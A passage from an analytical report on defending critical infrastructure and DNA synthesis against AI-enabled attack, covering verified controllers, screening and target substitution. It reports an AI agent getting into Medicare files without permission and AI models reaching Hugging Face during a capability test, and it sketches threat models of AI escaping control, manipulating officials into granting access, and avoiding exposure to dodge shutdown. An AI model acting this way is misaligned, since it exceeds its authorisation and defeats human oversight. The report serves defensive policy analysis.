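| Unitronics water controllers, 2023 | Internet access with a default password or none | Manual operation, some loss of supply | No | New passwords, removal from the internet |
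| Polish railways, 2023 | Unauthenticated radio signal | Delays | No, trains stopped safely | Authenticated radio |
| Airport check-in, September 2025 | Ransomware in a shared system | Delays and cancellations | No | Manual backup, perhaps verified software |
| Heathrow substation, March 2025 | Neglected fault in a transformer | Airport closed for a day | No | Maintenance, with verified switching for a faster recovery |
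| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Software flaw that an AI agent found | Unauthorised access to files | No | Verified software |

A verified controller would have been important in only two of these nine cases, the Iberian blackout and the recovery at Heathrow, and neither was an attack. In most of the attacks, the weakness was a password, a network setting or a signal that anyone could send. No attacker needed to feed false sensor data to a controller, although researchers have shown how to do it.

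These cases are a poor sample of infrastructure failures. They are well known because they were large, unusual or politically important, and because somebody found out what had happened. The incident at the smaller heat plant nearly went unrecorded because it was mistaken for a contractor's error. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing old runs. Subtle attacks on software may be underrepresented, since a default password is easier to spot afterwards than a flaw only the attacker knows about.

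The table is also biased against verified controllers in a more important way. Conventional automation, with simple rules and generous margins, ran nearly all the equipment in these cases, whereas verified controllers are meant to let AI take over such work safely. If battery and solar operators give AI agents direct control, as Dragos says some have begun to do, unsafe decisions by controllers could become much more common. These cases are weak evidence about how often verified control would then prevent a disaster, but much better evidence that it would not have stopped the attacks that have already happened.

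### Whether AI attackers would behave differently

Human attackers may have relied on default passwords because these were the easiest way in, and AI could make other ways easy too. Steffenson argues that AI can speed up and automate work that once took a nation-state months of careful reconnaissance, and can give many more people that ability.

The Polish attackers tried to reach some motor controls at the smaller heat plant, but they used the wrong network port and gave up. Their attack on the wind farms appears to have been partly automated, and when it failed on one device it did not continue to the next addresses in that part of the network. A persistent AI agent would probably have kept trying. The Medicare agent moved on to a second agency when the first resisted, and then found a flaw that required no password.

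An example with invented figures shows how this could change the value of each remedy. Suppose that 60% of sites have a default password, and that all of them run software with an undiscovered flaw. Human attackers manage to find and use the flaw at 5% of sites, while AI attackers manage it at 60%. If the two weaknesses are independent, attackers could get into the following shares of sites:

| Defence | Human attackers | AI attackers |
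|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 84% |
| New passwords only | 5% | 60% |
| Verified software only | 60% | 60% |

New passwords provide nearly all the protection against the human attackers, and verification hardly seems worth paying for. The two remedies are equally effective against the AI attackers, but most sites remain open to them unless the owner adopts both. An investigator who studied only past break-ins would therefore underestimate the value of verified software. Owners should still change passwords first, because doing so takes minutes and an AI attacker would exploit the old ones too.

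How far real AI attackers will differ is uncertain. The Medicare agent was not trying to cause damage, and there are no reports that the OpenAI models that gained access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were either. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says those models were taking a test of their maximum ability in cyberattacks. Both incidents show that AI can get into systems without permission, but not that it could work out how to wreck a turbine. That requires knowledge of the particular plant, some of which may not be stored on any computer.

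Some of the protection in these cases did not depend on the attacker's skill. The Polish wind farms kept generating because the devices the attackers destroyed had no part in generation. A more capable intruder could have attacked the turbines as well, and CERT Polska warns that these attackers had enough access to disrupt generation. But losing all 30 farms would not have brought down the grid, because the rest of the system could make up for them.

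## Whether biosecurity can be made a bounded domain

Biosecurity, the protection of people against dangerous organisms and toxins, is harder to bound than power, water or logistics. Engineers can say exactly what a power grid or a water tank must not do, but biosecurity has no equivalent of the tank's 100 cubic metre limit. Whether a piece of DNA is dangerous depends on what its products do inside a living body, which biologists only partly understand.

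An engineer who is unsure about the inflow to the tank can keep the level lower, because 90 is always safer than 97. But no general rule makes a DNA sequence, which is written in four chemical letters, steadily safer. Changing one letter may have no effect, or it may alter what a protein does.

Most proposals for guarantees therefore start with the DNA synthesiser. They differ in how much biology the proof has to contain.

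### A list of approved sequences

Tegmark and Omohundro considered a scenario from the Center for AI Safety in which terrorists use AI to design a virus and then have its DNA made. They wanted to stop such an attack at every stage. An AI would release a biochemical design only if the design was "provably safe for humans", and a DNA synthesiser would not run without a proof of safety.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said this was asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". By his account, about 40% of the RNA (the molecule that cells copy from DNA) in humans is unknown. Researchers had recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and had little idea what it was doing. He said a proof would also need quantum chemistry far beyond what anyone can do.

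Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop the synthesiser from making anything else. If $A$ is the list, the property to prove is

$$\text{the machine makes } x \;\Rightarrow\; x \in A$$

This needs no microbiology because it is a claim about software and hardware, much like the claim that a network allows only permitted connections. The hard engineering problem is preventing anyone from tampering with the machine. Omohundro is right about this narrower proposal, but Hatfield-Dodds's reading of the 2023 paper was fair, since "provably safe for humans" is a biological claim.

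The board would have to judge whether the sequences on the list are harmless, because the proof would not show this. It would be relying on the same incomplete biology, and its caution would hold back research. A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ from it by one letter and about 4.5 million that differ by two. Biologists routinely make variants to find out what they do, so a board that approved sequences one at a time would stop much of this work. It could instead approve whole families, such as every one-letter variant of a harmless gene, but it would need a reason to believe that all of them are harmless.

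An approved list works well for a factory that makes the same few products or a hospital machine that makes a fixed set of diagnostic tests, but poorly for a research laboratory.

### Sequences that might let a virus into a cell

Ammann's proposal includes only a small part of biology in the proof. Dickson had argued that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole human body, molecule by molecule. Ammann answers that only a precise prediction, such as how often a patient will cough, would require this, and that showing a virus cannot enter human cells is enough to guarantee that it cannot infect people.

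A model would take each protein that the virus's genes encode and pair it with each protein on the surface of human cells. It would then simulate a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres and ask whether the pair could help the virus enter. Let $P(s)$ be the proteins encoded by a sequence $s$, $M$ the human surface proteins, and $b(p,m)$ an upper limit on how strongly $p$ and $m$ can interact. The gatekeeper would allow the sequence only if

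$$b(p,m) < \theta \quad \text{for every } p \in P(s) \text{ and } m \in M$$

where $\theta$ is a level too weak for entry. Like the tank's assumption about inflow, this is a sound overapproximation, so $b$ may be too high but never too low.

The logic is good, because a virus has to enter a cell to multiply, but $b$ is hard to obtain. AI can predict how proteins fit together, but a prediction that is usually accurate is not an upper limit. If a model gives a pair a score of 4 and the danger starts at 10, the pair passes if the model is never wrong by more than 5, but fails if the error could be as large as 7. Nobody has a certified limit on the error that holds for every protein someone might design.

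Even small errors add up when there are many pairs to check. Suppose there are 3,000 human surface proteins, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly appearing to interact with a harmless protein. If the errors are independent, the chance that the gatekeeper blocks the harmless protein is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{3000} \approx 26\%$$

For a harmless sequence that encodes ten proteins, the chance is about 95%. Hatfield-Dodds's worry that sound models will be too loose to be useful applies more strongly here than it did to pumps.

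Even with a perfect model, the rule would block some valuable sequences. Ammann acknowledges that it would exclude some helpful gene therapies, which often use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. Many drugs work by binding to proteins on the cell surface, so a rule based on binding alone would block them too. Vaccine researchers also need the proteins that viruses use to enter cells, because vaccines often teach the immune system to recognise them.

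The guarantee is also narrower than "safe". It concerns viruses that infect humans, and leaves out toxins and diseases of crops and livestock.

### Allowing a sequence when there is an antidote

Ammann sketches a wider system that would do less harm to medicine. Binding would no longer be enough to ban a sequence. Researchers would tag each fragment that might help a virus enter cells, then look for an antibody that neutralises the protein it encodes. Synthesisers would refuse to make a fragment only if researchers could not find such an antibody. The antibodies would go into a database, clinics would be able to make them on the spot, and a monitoring network would sequence genetic material from the environment to look for the tagged fragments.

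The proof would then show instead that, for every tagged protein a synthesiser can make, the database holds an antibody that neutralises it in the model. This rule would allow more research than a ban on everything that binds, but it would still ban proteins with no known antidote, which researchers looking for an antidote most need to study.

An antibody design protects nobody until the antibody reaches patients. Suppose an outbreak doubles every three days and the monitoring network finds it at 100 infections. If clinics need 30 days to start treating people, there will be about 100,000 infections by then, compared with 1,600 if they need 12 days. The delay depends on factories, transport and staff, so no proof about proteins can determine it. Pathogens also evolve, and the virus that causes Covid-19 changed until most of the early antibody treatments stopped working against it.

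Ammann says that this is too hard for current technology and offers it as an illustration, in the hope that AI will speed up biology enormously. It is a reasonable research goal, but it would be a mistake to count on it as a defence for the next few years. Hatfield-Dodds's objection does not apply to the approved list, but it is a strong objection to this plan.

### What screening software can recognise

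Companies that make DNA already screen orders without any such guarantee. Their software compares each order with known hazards, and staff look into possible matches and check who the customer is.

AI that designs proteins has made it harder to screen DNA orders by comparing them with known proteins of concern, because a designed protein may work like a known one without closely resembling it. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies to test screening tools against such designs, and some got past the software. They then developed patches that made the tools much better at flagging altered proteins of concern.

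This is encouraging because it shows that defenders can repair screening software quickly once they know about a gap. It does not prove that the software will catch every dangerous design, however. The patched tools did better on the designs tested, but the researchers acknowledge that detection remains incomplete, according to Science Media Centre Spain (2025). They also warned that some of their data and code should stay out of public repositories because people could misuse them. This makes screening hard to verify in the usual way, because a complete specification of dangerous DNA would be dangerous to publish, whereas a regulator can publish the voltage limits for a power grid and let everyone check the proof.

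Screening may soon require harder judgements. In a response to the US government, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) wants the definition of a "sequence of concern" to move beyond lists of regulated organisms and reflect the sequence's hazard, with 18 months allowed for the change. A hazard-based definition should miss fewer threats and delay fewer harmless orders. But estimating an order's hazard, unlike matching it against a list, is not a bounded problem.

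NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio as a proof of concept for watermarking AI-generated proteins without harming their function. A DNA company could use the watermark as evidence of where a design came from, though not of whether it is hazardous. The company could learn little from an order without a watermark, since the designer may have used a tool that doesn't add one.

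### A proof about messages

Formal methods have already been useful in one part of screening. SecureDNA is a free system that lets a synthesiser check an order against a database of hazards while keeping both the order and the database secret. In simplified form, the synthesiser converts a piece of the order $x$ into a number $h(x)$ and disguises it with a random exponent $r$. Key servers apply a secret key $k$, which they hold in separate parts so that no single server knows all of it. The synthesiser then removes the disguise:

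$$h(x) \;\to\; h(x)^r \;\to\; h(x)^{rk} \;\to\; h(x)^k$$

The database contains $h(d)^k$ for each known hazard $d$, so it can look for a match without seeing $x$.

Mathematicians had already proved that SecureDNA's cryptography was sound. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined the messages that the working software sends, using a tool that lists every essentially different way an exchange can go when an attacker controls the network. The design was supposed to let the synthesiser and the servers verify each other's identity, but only the synthesiser could do so. A well-known protocol from 1978 had a similar flaw, which went unnoticed for 17 years until a researcher applied a tool of this kind.

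Sherman and colleagues proposed a correction and proved that it gives both sides the assurance they need. SecureDNA adopted it in version 1.1.0, a change of about five lines of code. The case is a small success for formal verification in biosecurity. It also fits the pattern Fonseca and colleagues found, where the bugs were next to the part that people had proved correct.

The analysis did not cover the biology. Sherman and colleagues state that one of SecureDNA's goals is to return a valid answer about whether an order is in the database. A dangerous sequence that nobody has added to the database would get the valid answer "no".

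### Who has to screen

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium is an industry group whose members screen orders voluntarily and hold an estimated 80% of the world market. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) infers from this that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. The estimate predates the latest US rules, and market share is only a rough guide to the share of orders. The rest of the market is spread widely. IBBIS, a non-profit that promotes screening, has mapped more than 700 companies in 81 countries that provide synthetic DNA or RNA, including resellers and makers of synthesisers. More than 500 of them would need to screen to be sure of complying with local policy, according to a copy of IBBIS's page on Longterm Wiki.

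On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening compulsory for part of the American market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. NIST will also attack the software to look for weaknesses. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

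Current federal screening policy does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money. Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by every company that sells to American customers (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in favour of legislation (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel initiatives in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules may spread abroad because foreign companies want to sell to American customers.

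IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* sets targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90% applied to the companies that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random company would have about a 72% chance of being caught. The plan therefore also calls for enough secrecy that a criminal cannot tell which companies might let an order through. These measures would greatly improve screening, but they would fall far short of guaranteeing that every dangerous order is caught.

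### Proved machines among unproved ones

All of this is easier to enforce when a few large companies make most of the world's DNA. Carter's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* describes how a new generation of machines would let laboratories make their own DNA instead of ordering it from a company that screens orders.

The new American policy deals with this by requiring a benchtop machine to refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under tested conditions. This check is a gatekeeper in Dalrymple and colleagues' sense, though the policy requires tests rather than a mathematical proof. A proof could add assurance that no command from a hacked computer can make the machine skip the check.

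The requirement covers only new machines. Many older ones are already in use, and manufacturers may offer to buy them back but do not have to, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The non-profit Sentinel Bio says in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) that, as far as it can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

How useful a proved machine is in such a market depends on the threat. If nine laboratories in ten have one, an AI that breaks into the network of a random laboratory has a 90% chance of finding a machine it cannot misuse. A careless or disloyal employee at one of those nine cannot misuse the machine either. But a person who can choose which machine to buy can avoid the proved ones as long as someone still sells unproved ones. Proved machines are therefore a reasonable defence against intruders, Omohundro's main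 concern. To work against determined buyers, they need a law that covers the whole market, and tested machines under such a law would probably do more against these buyers than proved machines without it.

Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that screening may become less robust than they had hoped. They say that recent technical advances have made screening gene-length orders insufficient by itself, and that AI agents may make many current methods inadequate without further patches. They remain optimistic about the patches, but are starting work on other points of control, such as companies that carry out experiments for clients.

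### Defences that need no model of the pathogen

王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness. The OpenAI Foundation gives priority to defences that work against any pathogen. Zaremba lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, early detection and medical countermeasures. Detection and drugs still depend somewhat on what the pathogen is, much more than masks and clean air do.

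A standard model of airborne infection shows why. If $D$ is the dose of infectious particles that a person breathes in, measured in suitable units, the chance of infection is

$$P = 1 - e^{-D}$$

In a well-mixed room the dose is roughly proportional to $1/Q$, where $Q$ is the supply of clean air. Suppose an afternoon in an office with one sick colleague gives a dose of 0.5, and so a 39% chance of infection. Tripling the supply of clean air cuts the dose to about 0.17 and the chance to 15%. The engineer who installs the filters doesn't need to know which virus the colleague has, whether it came from a laboratory, or what its proteins do.

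Clean air could slow an epidemic without ending it, so the combination of measures matters more than any one of them. Suppose each sick person would otherwise infect three others, and 80% of infections happen in buildings where cleaner air prevents 61% of them. Each sick person would then infect about 1.5 others on average, and the disease would still spread. If masks prevented 40% of the remaining infections, the average would fall to 0.92 and the outbreak would shrink. These figures are invented, and real buildings vary a great deal.

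Filters do little against diseases that spread by touch, food or insects, and they act only after someone has released the pathogen. Fitting them in millions of buildings would be slow and expensive. But they don't block research or require a secret list, and they would also reduce ordinary colds and flu, which gives building owners a reason to install them before any attack.

Ventilation is also much better suited to proof than a genome. Fans have known capacities, sensors can measure airflow, and the specification is a single inequality, $Q \ge Q_{\min}$, that must hold whenever people are in the building. A verified controller could keep a hospital's air supply at or above that limit while saving energy at night. The proof would not need a model of biology, and the ventilation would make people in the wards safer even from pathogens that no screening database contains.

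## Whether attackers move to what remains unprotected

Human attackers and AIs can look for a weaker target. If one town's waterworks becomes too hard to attack, they may try the next town's, or attack something other than water. This is target substitution, which criminologists call displacement. The more it happens, the less a country gains by protecting only what engineers can model. Clean air in one hospital, by contrast, protects its patients even if no other building has it, because a virus can't look for a building with worse ventilation.

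### Four targets

Suppose that successful attacks on four targets would cause losses of 100, 80, 60 and 40, and that hardening a target cuts its loss to 10. A storm is equally likely to hit any of them, so its expected loss is the average of the four. An attacker who wants to do the most damage picks the largest:

$$\text{storm: } \tfrac{1}{4}(L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4) \qquad \text{attacker: } \max(L_1, L_2, L_3, L_4)$$

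Hardening the first target lowers the expected loss from 70 to 47.5 for the storm, but only from 100 to 80 for the attack, because the attacker moves to the second target.

| Targets hardened | Loss from a storm | Loss from the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 100 |
| First | 47.5 | 80 |
| First and second | 30 | 60 |
| First, second and third | 17.5 | 40 |
| All four | 10 | 10 |

Each successive project is worth less against storms, so at some point it makes sense to stop. Against the attacker, the first three projects are worth 20 each and the last is worth 30, because it removes the last unhardened target. The order of the projects also matters more against the attacker. Hardening only the second target helps against storms, but the attacker would still choose the first. Zhuang and Bier (2007) call protection against deliberate attack fundamentally different from protection against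 natural disasters for this reason.

The attacker in the table can attack anything, but real attackers have limited skills. If there are four equally likely attackers and each knows how to attack a different target, none can switch. Hardening the first target then lowers the expected loss from 70 to 47.5, as it does for storms. If each attacker can instead choose between two targets, and every pair is equally likely, hardening the first target lowers the expected loss from about 87 to about 67. Broader skills raise the expected loss and reduce the share of it that hardening one target removes.

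### When the other targets need electricity

Now suppose the fourth target is the power grid. A direct attack on it costs 40, but the blackout also causes half the loss that direct attacks on the other three would cause, since they need electricity to work:

$$40 + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 + 80 + 60) = 160$$

The grid, which looked like the least important target, is now the most attractive. Hardening the other three achieves nothing against this attacker, because a verified pump controller can't move water without power. Hardening only the grid lowers the loss from 160 to 100. Backup generators that prevented half of the knock-on damage would also lower it to 100.

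Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), calls weaknesses of this kind systemic. Another example is many organisations relying on the same supplier or software. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, recommend checking how failures could spread between connected systems before giving an AI a role in any of them. A government that ranks targets only by the direct damage an attack would cause could spend most of its budget in the wrong places.

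Securing one target can also make a connected one safer, instead of sending the attacker there. The attackers who shut down the smaller Polish heat plant came in through a wind farm's router, so a better password on the router would have protected both sites.

### Hijackers and metal detectors

The best-known evidence of substitution comes from aircraft hijackings. American airports began installing metal detectors in January 1973, and a 1978 study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the following three years. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler asked what the hijackers had done instead.

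Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, separated by type. They combined two statistical methods, which in simplified form give the equation

$$y_t = c + A\,y_{t-1} + B\,z_t + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter $t$, and $z_t$ records which policies were in force. The constants $c$ set the starting levels, and $e_t$ is whatever the equation can't explain. The matrix $A$ allows a change in one type of attack to affect the others later, and $B$ measures the effect of each policy on every type. An analyst who looked only at hijackings would have seen that the detectors worked but missed any side effects.

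The detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers hold hostages inside a building. Fortifying American embassies similarly reduced barricade missions and increased assassinations in the long run. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complicated attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one.

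Kidnappings, which replaced some hijackings, caused more casualties than hijackings did in the 1970s (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023, *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*). Some hijackers also got past the metal detectors with plastic guns or bottles of liquid that they said would burn.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, summarises a 2006 review of five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security led to about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant. This looks like nearly complete substitution, but four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they don't confirm it independently. Another change around 1973 could have skewed all their results.

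### When a target is too secure

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, asked how a defender should spend money when the attacker can see the defences and respond. In their model, the defender's spending determines $p_i$, the probability that an attack on target $i$ would succeed. The attacker then picks the target with the highest $a_i p_i$, where $a_i$ is the value to the attacker of a successful attack on target $i$. The defender has to guess each $a_i$.

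One of their results is that a target can be too secure, even if the extra security is free. Take a bus depot whose loss would cost 20 and a power station whose loss would cost 100. Attacks on either succeed half the time, and the attacker is equally likely to choose either. The expected loss is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 30$$

Now someone gives the depot a verified system that cuts an attacker's chance of success there to 10%. If the attacker's two values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that the attacker chooses the depot also falls to 10%. The expected loss becomes

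$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 45.2$$

The depot is much safer, but the country is worse off because the attacker now usually attacks the power station. A utility regulator should therefore be wary of verifying whatever is easiest to verify, because the programme could do harm if the easy cases are minor targets.

In an earlier draft report on the same research, also called *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) imagines a technology that makes a building invulnerable but is affordable only for buildings with more than 100 storeys. Attackers could then choose a building with 99. Bier concludes that hardening individual targets is worthwhile only when few targets are attractive. If a country has one large water system in its capital and hundreds of small ones elsewhere, the chance of an attack on any particular small one may be too low to justify defending it.

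Verified software weakens this conclusion, because the model assumes that each additional target costs about as much to defend as the last. Software, unlike guards, can be copied, so a town can install its neighbour's firewall fairly cheaply.

Bier also finds that separate owners spend too much in total, because each gains by diverting attackers to somebody else. The opposite worry is that water companies spend too little, because their customers get most of the benefit. Both problems are real, and both call for a central authority to decide which sites matter most to the country.

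In the model, the defender does better by making the defences public, because attackers then avoid the strongest ones. A proof certificate is an unusually convincing way to publicise a defence, although attackers can also study its assumptions.

### Where attackers did not move

Criminologists have found much less displacement than the airport studies did. Guerette and Bowers examined 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, and found displacement in 26% of their 574 observations. In 27%, crime also fell where the project had not tried to reduce it. A review of projects covering larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), found no significant overall evidence of either effect.

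Some later research on terrorism supports this. In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018) tested whether tighter security in the United States after 11 September 2001 had moved attacks to American targets abroad. Using data from 1994 to 2013, they found that attacks had fallen at home and abroad. They suggest that most foreign groups hostile to the United States were busy with local conflicts and found distant targets hard to reach.

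However, *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), by the same researchers, reports that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23% to about 64%. The rise was smaller but still significant when Iraq and Afghanistan were excluded, and there was no such change for other countries' targets. Neither study isolates the effect of hardening, because the United States was also fighting wars and hunting terrorist groups at the time.

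Israel's West Bank barrier is a more direct test of a physical defence. *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2017) compared attacks near different sections of the barrier from 1999 to 2011. The barrier and the security operations around it reduced attacks with "little if any apparent displacement", though in some places attackers turned to opportunistic attacks that needed less planning. *Walls and Strategic Innovation in Violent Conflict* (Nanes and Bachus) also found fewer attacks in Israel when the barrier was more secure, and evidence that attackers had changed their strategies.

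The two sets of findings are compatible if attackers switch only when they have a good alternative. Kidnapping could bring a ransom, a release of prisoners and wide publicity, just as hijacking could, and the same groups could do it. A group based thousands of miles away may have no comparable way to hurt the United States.

### An attacker with many skills and many copies

AI removes some of the limits that seem to have held human attackers back. It doesn't need to travel, and a model that can break into a water company can probably try a bank or a hospital as well. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that many criminals already don't mind whom they attack, and that internet scans help them find the weakest targets. AI agents could choose more carefully, for instance by weighing how vulnerable and valuable each target is. Lohn also suggests that substitution could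 become harder if AI gave every small organisation the defences of a large company, because there would be fewer weakly defended targets to move to.

GreyNoise's *AI Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG MF* describes a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program that offices use to manage printing, in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to break into at least 395 organisations in 48 countries. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, the attacker's tools could handle up to 200 targets at once and retry failures for up to 100 rounds. Blackpoint Cyber found that AI mainly reduced the human work needed, and that the break-ins did not depend on a new technique. If AI can do this work for other kinds of attack too, the example with fixed skills will become less realistic.

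But the campaign also suggests a weakness in the substitution argument, because the agents went after hundreds of vulnerable organisations and did not have to pick one. Suppose an attacker with enough agents hits all four targets in the earlier example at the same time. The total loss is 280, and hardening the first target lowers it by the full 90, to 190. The attacker can't recover that loss by moving to another target, because it has already attacked them all. This attacker does far more damage than one who has to choose, but hardening any one target is also worth more.

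The terrorism research is therefore a poor guide to how often AI attackers would switch. Its low estimates partly reflect distance, local loyalties and limited skill, which need not apply to an AI. The finding most likely to carry over is that attackers move to whatever serves the same purpose, because this depends more on their goals than on human limits. It is therefore important to know what an AI attacker's goal is.

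### Routes that bypass utilities

An attacker who wants to cause the most damage might well choose a power grid. An AI seeking power or resources might leave the grid alone, since the data centres it runs on need electricity. Published analyses of AI threats include several routes to catastrophe that don't require attacking a utility. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the threats to national security into rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research list critical infrastructure, the military and AI research among the settings where loss of control would be especially dangerous.

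Hardening utilities would do almost nothing to stop persuasion and fraud. Stix and colleagues warn that an advanced AI could manipulate badly informed users into giving it too much access. It might persuade an official to approve a contract, or trick a company into a payment and use the money to hire people. Proofs about a pump or a firewall don't cover these decisions. The exception is fraud aimed at the equipment itself. A gatekeeper that limits how many substations a control room can disconnect would work as well against a deceived operator as against a stolen password, and could at least slow such an attack.

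Hardening infrastructure also leaves political and economic power largely unprotected. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's economic strength to depend increasingly on how many advanced AI chips it has. They warn that a state with sole control of superintelligence might use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian government permanent. Such a government would have no reason to attack its own grid, and a reliable grid would help it rule. Hardening would help mainly against outsiders who threatened a blackout to get their way.

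Hardening utilities would protect against only some military threats. One of the "superweapons" that Hendrycks and colleagues consider is an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Verified software on power and water systems would slow such an attack and might stop it. Of the published catastrophe scenarios, this is the one that the proposal to harden utilities fits best. The proposal would not protect against most of the other superweapons, such as new kinds of drones, or sensors that reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding. Electromagnetic pulse devices would damage electronics however well the software was written. DARPA's helicopter showed that verification can protect military vehicles too, but protecting them would require a separate programme for the armed forces.

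AI research itself may be the route that hardened utilities affect least. AI that designs better AI does so inside data centres, and a more reliable grid would help keep them running. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the most dangerous projects, starting with covert cyberattacks. Verified software could weaken this deterrent by making data centres very hard to sabotage that way. A frightened rival might then give up, or might consider a missile strike instead, which would be a particularly dangerous kind of target substitution. But the same software would also make it harder for criminals to steal a powerful model.

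These analyses don't estimate how likely each route is, so nobody can use them to work out what share of the total danger passes through infrastructure. But they show that the share is well below 100%, even without counting routes nobody has thought of.

### What partial protection can still achieve

Supporters of hardening can accept all this, because preventing the largest losses may be enough to make partial protection worthwhile. Suppose the attacker hits all four targets at once, and society can recover from a total loss of up to 150. Without protection the loss is 280, a catastrophe. Hardening the first two targets reduces it to 120, which is terrible but survivable. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, which applies Bier and colleagues' model to transport, treats deflecting attacks to less important targets as a legitimate aim. Bier says that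 occasional small attacks may even be a sign that the defences are working.

This argument is convincing for attacks on infrastructure if the defender has accounted for how services depend on each other. If the unhardened targets include the grid that the others need, the loss could still be far above 150. The argument also depends on the bypass routes being less destructive, which is plausible for ordinary fraud but not for a permanent dictatorship or a loss of control over superintelligence.

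Protection can also make an attack not worth the trouble. Bier extends the model with an opportunity cost $K$, meaning whatever the attacker gives up by attacking, so that an attack happens only if

$$\max_i\,(a_i p_i) > K$$

In the four-target example, suppose the attacker gains as much as the defender loses and has an opportunity cost $K$ of 50. After the defender hardens two targets, the third is still worth attacking because it yields 60. Hardening the third leaves no target worth more than 40, so the attacker gives up and the defender's loss falls from 60 to zero. Incomplete protection can therefore work very well once it passes a threshold. The threat of prison raises $K$ for human criminals but not for an AI. An AI that had escaped control might still hold back from an attack likely to expose it, because people could then try to shut it down.

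Mathematical work on layered defences supports the idea that moderate improvements can greatly raise an attacker's costs. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a target with $n$ layers of defence, each of which fails with probability $p$. If $N$ attacks are independent of each other, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - p^n)^N$$

With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attacks succeeds is about one in 1,000. By the same calculation, nine more layers would keep the risk below that level even against 5,000 attacks. An attacker who learns from failures is harder to stop, since a broken layer stays broken until someone notices and repairs it. In Lohn's example, 100,000 such attackers face 15 layers. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt carries a 5% risk of detection.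 The chance that at least one attacker gets through undetected is still less than 5%.

These results depend on the layers failing independently. One stolen administrator's password could open several layers at once, as could a flaw in a component they all use. Lohn also models a single target, so the calculations don't cover what happens when attackers move to a neighbour with three layers. But for a utility that many others depend on, even a defence that only sends attackers elsewhere may be worth the money.

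Protecting one target can buy time even if attackers move to another, provided the next route is slower. An AI that can't cause a blackout overnight might have to spend months gaining influence over officials, which would give people more chances to notice and respond if they were watching for it. A government that hardens its grid should therefore also spend some money on finding out what an attacker would try next.

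## Whether protection can be deployed before attackers outpace it

Time helps defenders only if they can protect systems faster than attackers learn to break into them. Protecting systems with verified software requires producing the proofs and then installing the software at thousands of sites. For decades the proofs were the slow part. In 2026 AI made them far quicker to produce, but it also made attacks quicker, and budgets, trials and ageing equipment still slow installation.

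### What a proof used to cost

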